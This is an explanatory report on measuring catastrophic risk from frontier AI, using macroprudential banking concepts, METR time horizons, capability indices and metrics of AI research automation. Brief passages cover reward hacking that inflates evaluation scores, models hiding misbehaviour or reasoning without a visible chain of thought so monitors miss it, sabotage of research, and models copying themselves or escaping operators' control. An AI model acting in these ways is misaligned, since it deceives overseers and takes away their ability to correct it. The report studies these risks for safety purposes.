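# Leading indicators and per-developer measures of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

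## Two questions: is the risk growing, and who is adding to it?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts these systems, which can perform a wide range of tasks, with the narrow systems that most AI risk standards cover. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Catastrophic risk is the probability that these developers' systems cause harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic loss or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Monitoring that risk requires finding out whether the total is growing and how much of it comes from each developer. Bank supervisors have worked on the same two questions for more than two decades, and much of the method for answering them comes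 from that work.

Discussion of catastrophe from AI centres on misuse and loss of control. In cases of misuse, someone could use a model to help make and spread a dangerous pathogen, or to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids, hospitals or banks. In cases of loss of control, an AI system could act so independently, for instance by copying itself to other machines, that its operators could no longer correct or stop it, even though nobody had set out to do harm.

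The threshold for calling a harm catastrophic is partly a matter of choice. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023 and since replaced, set it at "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", and counted only harm that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous reason for these figures, and that a company could argue for a higher death threshold to place its own system at a lower risk level. She also finds "directly caused" too narrow, since AI could contribute to a disaster through a long chain of events such as an arms race between states. This objection matters for assigning risk to particular companies, because more parties contribute to the outcome when the chain is longer.

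### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator is a quantity that changes early enough before a harm for someone to act, while a lagging indicator changes only once the harm has begun. A count of damaging incidents is a lagging indicator. The length of task that a model can finish without help might be a leading indicator, if more capable systems are also more dangerous.

Finance has leading indicators with a track record. In October 2011 the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements sent the G20 governments a progress report on monitoring financial risk, *Macroprudential Policy Tools and Frameworks*. According to the report, growth in credit and asset prices, taken together, can signal a build-up of risk two to four years before a crisis. Market measures such as the extra interest that lenders demand from risky borrowers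 move at about the same time as the stress, so a supervisor learns from them that trouble has already arrived.

Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the harm in question. A count of small AI incidents lags the small harms it records, but it could lead a large one if small and large failures share their causes. A purely lagging measure is close to useless for preventing catastrophe, since it would change only after one had happened.

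### What "exposure" can mean

The word "exposure" has several meanings in writing on risk. *Exposure* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), uses it for the people, housing and other assets in hazard-prone areas. A bank's exposure to property usually means the amount it has lent to that sector. For a frontier developer, it helps to distinguish three quantities.

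- **Exposure score:** a rating of how much hazard one developer's systems create, given their capability, autonomy, reach and safeguards.
- **Contribution:** the part of the total risk that a stated rule assigns to one developer.
- **Vulnerability:** how badly one developer would be hit by a failure elsewhere in the sector. Finance often calls this exposure too.

A developer's exposure score is based on that developer alone, but its contribution to the total risk also depends on the other developers. Suppose two companies offer models that would be about equally useful to a bioterrorist, and both have high exposure scores. If one company withdrew its model, the total risk might hardly fall, because the bioterrorist would use the other. How much each company contributes then depends on the rule for dividing the risk between them.

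Contribution and vulnerability are easier to confuse, because the same statistics can measure both. Adrian and Brunnermeier's *CoVaR* (2016) measures how strongly trouble at one financial institution is associated with trouble in the whole system. An analyst can use it to estimate how much the system's risk rises when a given bank is in distress, which identifies the banks whose distress is most dangerous to everyone else. The analyst can also estimate how much a bank's risk rises when the system is in distress, to find the banks most at risk in a crisis, and these may be different banks. Among AI companies, a small firm that builds everything on a larger rival's model may add little to the total risk and still be badly hurt when that model fails.

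Vulnerability has a broader sense in disaster work, where UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) covers any physical, social, economic or environmental condition that makes a community or system more susceptible to a hazard. In both senses, vulnerability is about the harm a party would suffer, whereas the exposure score measures the hazard that party creates.

### How bank supervisors came to separate the questions

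"Macroprudential" means concerned with the safety of a whole sector rather than of each firm alone. *The term "macroprudential"* (Clement, 2010) traces the word to work on international bank lending at the Bank for International Settlements in the late 1970s. Few people used it before the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which it became a buzzword.

Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the BIS, had already tried to give "macroprudential" a precise meaning in a speech to bank supervisors, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000). He distinguished microprudential supervision, which limits the likelihood that any individual institution fails, from macroprudential supervision, which limits the cost to the economy when a significant part of the financial system fails.

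Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, developed the distinction five years before the worst of the crisis. His essay *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation* (2003) compares a country's banks to the securities in an investment portfolio. A macroprudential supervisor cares about extreme losses on the portfolio as a whole. She decides how large a loss the system can tolerate, then sets each bank's requirements according to its marginal contribution, which is the amount it adds to the portfolio's risk. A microprudential supervisor sets requirements according to the risk of each bank in isolation. The portfolio's risk is then whatever these individual risks add up to, and the supervisor ignores any tendency of the banks to lose money at the same time.

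Borio also separated two dimensions of system-wide risk. The cross-sectional dimension is how risk is distributed across institutions at one moment, and the time dimension is how the total rises and falls over the years. He thought people were much better at judging the first. Rating agencies, for instance, pay particular attention to whether one borrower is riskier than another, and analysts find it especially hard to tell how the system's absolute level of risk is changing.

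After the crisis this became official doctrine. FSB, IMF and BIS's *Macroprudential policy tools and frameworks* (2011), an update for G20 ministers from February of that year, describes both dimensions under Borio's names and matches each with its own tool:

- For the time dimension, banks build up an extra layer of capital when credit grows fast relative to the size of the economy, and may draw on it when the boom ends. The standard range for this countercyclical buffer is 0 to 2.5% of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its riskiness.
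- For the cross-sectional dimension, supervisors identify the banks that matter most to the global system. They look at size, links to other firms, international activity and the number of other firms that could take over a bank's specialised services.

Credit growth helps a bank supervisor decide when to ask for more capital, but it does not single out a bank. To help decide how much to ask of a particular bank, the supervisor can use its size and connections, which don't show whether the whole system is overheating. *Elements of effective macroprudential policies* (IMF, FSB and BIS, 2016) still separated risks in this way, into those that build up over time and those that arise from links between institutions and the distribution of risk among them.

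### Why checking each firm misses both

The older view of financial stability fails in both dimensions. Crockett summed it up as "Financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound."

Assessing firms or models one at a time can miss the risk they pose together. In the late 1980s, many American savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, got into trouble at the same time. None was large enough to threaten the financial system alone, but as a group they were highly dangerous to it (Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, 2011). Kasirzadeh sees a similar gap in AI companies' safety policies, which test one model at a time. Several models that are each below the threshold for catastrophic risk might exceed it together, for instance if an attacker combined models that testers had found safe individually.

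Checks on individual firms also show little about change over time, partly because supervisors so often compare a firm with its peers. Crockett pointed out that this means treating the average as correct. If all banks lend more recklessly each year, none of them stands out. The usual measures of risk can even fall as the risk grows. In a boom, asset prices are high, lenders charge little extra for risk and banks set aside little money for losses, so measured risk is lowest near the peak of the cycle, when, with hindsight, actual risk was greatest. AI has no credit cycle, but peer comparison has the same problem there. If every frontier developer's systems grow more capable and more autonomous at the same pace, a ranking of developers doesn't change.

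A further reason is that firms react to one another. Borio argued that banks' collective behaviour partly creates the dangers around them, which a microprudential supervisor treats as given. It makes sense for one bank to lend less in a recession, but when all of them do, the recession deepens and their existing loans go bad. In a boom, a manager who holds back is sure to lose market share and has only a distant hope of winning it back in a slump. A frontier developer that delays a release for safety while its rivals carry on is in much the same position. Developers' choices can add up to a race even if each one looks reasonable to a reviewer who examines that company alone.

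Most oversight of frontier AI applies to a single model or release. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which proposes bank-style safety buffers for AI developers, classes both tests for dangerous capabilities and companies' own scaling policies as microprudential.

But one part of the banking argument does not transfer well to AI. Crockett and Borio held that supervisors should let the occasional bank fail, because the economy can absorb it and too much protection makes the survivors careless. In AI, a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe, such as a model helping to start a pandemic, whatever the other developers do. Checks on individual firms therefore matter more in AI than in banking. Even in banking, the FSB, IMF and BIS regard macroprudential policy as a complement to sound supervision of each firm, not a replacement for it.

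### Why neither answer gives the other

An invented example shows why an observer needs both measures. Suppose an index of total catastrophic risk from all frontier developers rises from 100 to 200 from one year to the next, while Developer A's share of that risk falls from 40% to 25%. Developer A's contribution, which is its share multiplied by the total, rises from 40 to 50.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
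|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 100 | 200 |
| Developer A's share | 40% | 25% |
| Developer A's contribution | 40 | 50 |
| Contribution of all other developers | 60 | 150 |

Developer A could truthfully announce that its share of the risk had dropped by more than a third, from 40% to 25%, even though the risk it creates rose by a quarter, from 40 points to 50. Because the total doubled, A would have had to halve its share, to 20%, just to keep its contribution at 40 points. The total alone is also a poor guide to A's conduct, because it doesn't show that A accounts for 10 of the additional 100 points and the other developers for 90.

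A's share can also rise while its contribution falls. If the total fell from 100 to 60 and A's share rose from 40% to 60%, A's contribution would fall from 40 to 36, but A would look worse in any ranking by share. A regulator who rewarded low shares would penalise A for improving more slowly than its rivals.

The arithmetic depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is a rule for dividing the total among developers, and where their risks interact, different rules give different shares. The second is that the index is proportional to risk, so that 200 means twice as much risk as 100.

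### Measuring something that has not happened

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so every measure of catastrophic risk is a proxy for something nobody has observed.

Borio and his BIS colleague Philip Lowe could test their warning signs for banking crises on 38 crises in 34 countries between 1960 and 1999, counting both the crises the signs would have predicted and the false alarms. Indicators of catastrophic AI risk can't be tested this way because there have been no AI catastrophes. When an indicator rises and no catastrophe follows, we cannot tell whether the alarm was false or just early.

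Kasirzadeh describes the problem in terms from the social sciences, where researchers often study things they cannot observe directly, such as the risk that a convicted person will reoffend. A statistical model estimates that risk from recorded facts such as criminal history. Any such estimate should be valid, meaning that it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning that different evaluators would reach the same result. Researchers eventually learn who reoffended and can correct the model. For AI catastrophe, they can check reliability now by giving two teams the same evidence, but they could check validity directly only if a catastrophe happened.

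She reads Anthropic's 2023 policy as a measurement model of this type. The company assigned each model a safety level based on its capabilities, its results on weapons-related tasks, its deployment setting and the findings of red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour). Each kind of evidence has gaps. For example, testers can try only a tiny part of what users might type, and they may be less inventive than a determined attacker. The safety levels also only rank models. Level 3 is more dangerous than level 2 by an unspecified amount, so nobody could use the levels to claim that risk had doubled or that one developer accounted for 25% of it.

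Borio described two views, in banking, of how much anyone can learn about the growth of a risk under these conditions. The sceptical view is that trying to measure how risk changes over time is almost fruitless, but that it is much easier to see that the economy is in a boom than to know whether the boom will last. On this view, banks should build up reserves in good times by a simple rule that needs no forecast. The more ambitious view, which Borio leaned towards, is that better indicators can support real judgements about the danger, and that stress tests can estimate how large the losses would be if it happened.

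AI researchers can already supply most of the evidence that the sceptical view requires. They can establish that systems are gaining capability faster than they did a few years ago, and a government could tie stricter precautions to that fact alone. The ambitious view requires a link from capability to harm. There is no stable scientific consensus on that link, and Ziosi and colleagues say the same of frontier AI safety in general.

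## Tracking the growth of capability

Capability is much easier to measure than catastrophe, and analysts can track it at several stages between the purchase of chips and the appearance of a dangerous skill. Spending and computing power increase first, often years before the resulting models exist. General ability rises when a new model finishes training. Testers can then check whether that model has a specific skill that could cause mass harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The early measures give the most warning but are the least direct measures of harm, because analysts have to guess what the money and chips will produce.

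### Compute, spending and efficiency

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. Data centres take years to plan and build, so someone who tracks construction and chip orders can anticipate a rise in compute long before the models exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, lists compute and capital investment among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. Compute follows from the economics of hardware, and investment reflects the judgement of informed people who have money at stake.

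Tracking compute alone understates the growth of capability because developers also improve how they train models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared models' capability with their training compute to separate the effects of more compute and better software. It found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls around sixfold each year. If a developer also used four times as much compute every year, its effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for efficiency, would grow around 24-fold a year. Efficiency gains also make fixed compute thresholds go out of date. If a law required safety tests above a certain amount of compute, a developer could match the capability of a model at that threshold with around a sixth of the compute after one year and a thirty-sixth after two.

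The efficiency estimate gives less warning than compute, because analysts can calculate it only after testing finished models. Capability growth can also speed up when compute growth does not. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, found this when it studied Anthropic from the inside in 2026.

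Training figures also leave out what developers spend running their models, which now do some of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* values the median researcher's use of coding agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step programming work) at $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed tracking how well a pretrained model predicts text, an indicator that lies between inputs and capability. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Lower values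 mean better predictions. A developer can calculate these values before it turns the model into a product, and they reflect efficiency gains that a count of compute leaves out.

OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, especially those that teach a model to reason at length, so anyone relying on perplexity would have missed it. The figures have improved again since GPT-5.3. Comparing perplexity between companies is even harder, because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

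### The time horizon

The best-known measure of general capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a model could do in practice. The time horizon also puts very different models on one scale. GPT-2, from 2019, could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks of around three hours, which is 5,400 times as long according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

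METR describes its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program marks the result, and people review any runs that look like cheating.
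3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero, so P is one half. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. It has a 77% chance on a half-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one. Its curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Real models show roughly the same ratio in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of Kwa and colleagues' paper.

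The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had no prior context for each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can do half of everything an experienced employee does in two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

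METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, which would require many more tasks and would be very sensitive to a few broken ones. For catastrophic risk, the right success rate depends on the threat. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need the model to succeed only once, but an AI system that had to stay undetected through a long operation would need to be far more reliable than 50%.

### From a doubling time to a yearly factor

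Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on a chart that plots horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. A doubling time of four months means the horizon grows about eightfold in a year.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and published doubling times from three starting points. The formula converts these doubling times to yearly growth factors.

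| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

A forecast depends heavily on which row it uses. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 320 minutes. From there, a year of growth would take the record to about 19 hours at the slowest rate and about 93 hours at the fastest. The fastest rate is also based on the least data. METR gives no confidence interval for it, and the whole revised series contains only 11 models that set a record. For the trend since 2023, the confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times a year. METR has since corrected a statistical mistake, so the January figures are slightly out of date.

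The slow rate has already misled at least one careful forecaster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She had started from the long-run trend and added a little in case it was speeding up. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

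*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that the fast rate can't last. It attributes the rate to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for success. Developers could raise spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but progress should slow once it is a large part, which the post predicted for 2026 or 2027. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That finding alone doesn't show whether progress has slowed, because growth can remain exponential with a longer doubling time.

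### The capability index

A capability index estimates one score per model from its results on many benchmarks. No single benchmark can cover several years of progress, because the questions that separate weak models are trivial for strong ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins 37 of them together. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope for that benchmark, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, as the values that best fit the observed scores. It doesn't need to test every model on every benchmark, because models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one link the two.

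Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Models with abilities of 130, 150, 170 and 190 would score 27%, 73%, 95% and 99%. The first 20 points of ability add 46 percentage points to the score, and the last 20 add only 4. Near 100%, a few faulty questions can affect scores more than a real difference in ability.

The units of the index are arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores therefore do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no one can convert a gain of 15 points into a percentage rise in risk.

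The index can still show whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Another Epoch AI analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

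These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in individual models' scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that interval is equivalent to about half a year of progress at the current rate.

An index that rises in a straight line can be consistent with a time horizon that grows exponentially, because METR's method uses the logarithm of task length. The two series differ mainly in how much progress sped up and when. Epoch AI finds a 90% acceleration in its own index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. METR's revised data suggest a larger change, since the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019. Both methods show that capability has grown faster since 2024, which is much better established than any particular rate.

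### Benchmarks and real work

Both measures rely mostly on tasks that a computer can grade. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so developers' training tends to improve the same skills that the tests measure. In its November update, METR added more open-ended tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

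In figures OpenAI published from its own research, its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were still below 50% on tasks of a few hours, eight months after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 12 hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

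In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the charts badly mislead people about both AI's current abilities and its future growth. He argues that the horizons forecasters extrapolate from the capability index greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can complete. His claim about current abilities is well supported. His claim about growth is weaker, because OpenAI's success rates doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

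The gap matters when a government ties precautions to a measurement. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions once AI can complete several-week software projects without help. That point could arrive much sooner by METR's chart than by OpenAI's records of real work.

### Dangerous capability in particular fields

A general index doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to fields beyond software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. So the doubling time for software is a reasonable first guess for another field, but the horizon has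 to be measured in that field.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures cyber capability in two ways. It sets separate hacking tasks that take a human expert a known amount of time, and uses the results to estimate a time horizon for cyber work. It also uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a full attack, so that testers can count the steps it completes. A range can expose a weakness that short tasks miss, because a model may manage every step separately but still fail to complete a long attack. However, a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one if nobody is defending it.

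Tests like these give later warning than compute does, because the results change only when a model already has some of the skill, but they measure something closer to the harm. A better score doesn't always mean more danger, since a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders as well as attackers. Sarma and colleagues advise looking at the balance between the two.

Testers also measure how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. Developers read that reasoning, known as the chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and they would see less if the model could do long tasks silently. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the silent 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. AISI's estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April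 2026 to predict that the figure could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra reached that level in September 2026, only a few months after the data ended, so the fitted trend gave far too little warning.

Tests of specific fields cover only the dangers that someone thought to test for. In December 2026 the US government and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption, following recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz concluded from this in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities people hadn't considered in advance.

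### How the measurements fail

A test suite can no longer measure how capable models are once they can do nearly everything in it. In January 2026, METR doubled its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31, and it had timed people on just 5 of those. Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's newer suite has much longer tasks, but the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still warns that measurement is becoming more difficult.

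Having few tasks also makes the result easy to shift. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for models at the time, mainly hacking contests and machine-learning work. Developers train their models for both, and one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's time horizon considerably.

Ordinary benchmarks saturate as well. Leading ones often do so within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) finds some approaching their ceilings within months. This is dangerous in a warning system because scores level off near the top, so progress appears to slow just as models become most capable. Contamination can instead make a model look more capable than it is, because the model can score well from memory if test questions have leaked into its training data.

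The human times are another weak point. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR relies on unrealistic tasks and a tiny, biased sample of people, and that its chart shows almost nothing of substance. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports part of that complaint. METR's method ignores people who failed a task, and including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could change more if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

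Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a problem that affects the estimated growth rate. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed that range between GPT-4 (under 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour). Some of the rapid doubling since 2023 may therefore be an artifact of using human time to measure difficulty.

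Faulty tasks and differences in the tools around a model also affect measured capability. In its January revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. With the new tasks included, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Benaich describes a coding experiment in which changing the tools, context and feedback raised the same model's success rate from 52.5% to 65.5%. An apparent gain between two models may therefore come partly from better tools around the second one.

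Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring system without doing the task. METR searches for such runs and rescores them, but the result can depend mostly on which score it assigns. One model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how the evaluators treated cheating, and neither figure is a good measure of how long a task the model could complete without cheating. The cheating is also useful evidence, since it shows that the model will sometimes get around its instructions when doing so is rewarded.

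### Unreleased models

METR's public chart leaves out unreleased models. It also lacks some released models, because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR has limited staff. In mid-2026 the chart still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Developers' strongest models can be months ahead of the public ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased when METR reported on the company in November, and all three were better than any model then public. With those models included, scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public models alone that capability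 jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace did not otherwise change.

This delay also matters for risk, because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could escape its operators' control during testing or while doing research inside the company. A trend based on release dates would reflect the model's abilities only afterwards, if at all. Outsiders can track such models only if developers give them access or publish internal results, and developers have a commercial reason not to. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its perplexity figures, he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

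## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

AI research acceleration is how many times faster a developer's models improve because AI does part of the research. It matters to forecasters because it changes the slope of every other trend. Suppose the best score on a capability index rises by 14 points a year. A government preparing for a further 42 points has three years, but only eighteen months if research doubles in speed. Each better model may then speed up work on the next. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

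Faster research could also bring defences and safety methods sooner. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, leave open whether the overall effect would be good or bad. They suspect that safety research is harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. For instance, if a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers may wrongly conclude that it has become safer. Regulators and other institutions may also be unable to work faster.

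Anyone can test a released model, but most of the evidence about research speed is in a developer's own records of how its staff spend their time, what its unreleased models can do and how it uses its chips.

### Fourteen possible metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some track how much of the research AI does or how fast AI improves. Others track the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They describe only the capability tests as leading indicators. The timings in this table for the other metrics are inferences from when each quantity would change.

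| Metric | What a company would record | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiments** | | |
| AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating a paper | Leads automation |
| Team comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Leads automation |
| Oversight drills | Share of staged sabotage that the company's checks catch | Leads oversight failures |
| Misalignment tests | How readily models sabotage work or cheat on it | Leads oversight failures |
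| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Lags automation |
| **Surveys** | | |
| Staff views | Self-reported AI use and productivity | Moves with automation |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research agendas, training runs and releases | Moves with automation |
| **Operational data** | | |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Moves with automation |
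| Oversight reviews | Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of checking | Lags oversight failures |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research | Lags small failures, may lead large ones |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Lags automation |
| Use of compute | Share that goes to running models inside the company | Moves with automation |
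| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Moves with automation |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Leads automation |

The capability tests give the earliest warning but are the furthest from real research, which has vaguer goals and takes longer. They can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is. Comparing human-AI teams with AI alone helps with this, because if the teams do better, the people are still contributing something. Whether they are correcting the AI's mistakes or just doing part of the work depends on how the experiment divides the tasks.

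Compute efficiency is closer to the outcome that matters, but it changes only after research has succeeded and doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements.

Several of the operational measures are ambiguous on their own. Capital share would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. A company might even hire more people as AI made each of them more productive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. They would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

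### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the early 2020s. It adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

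How much research the extra code represents depends on what else research requires. Economists often use a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If coding has a power of one third and the other inputs stay fixed, eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. With a power of one half, output rises 2.8 times. Kwa reaches a similar conclusion in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* from his own assumptions, including that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him.

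Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup is a leading indicator in Chan and colleagues' sense, since it measures a skill that researchers could use. But Anthropic reported the results itself, without an audit, days after filing to go public.

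Anthropic's automation index is closer to actual practice. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

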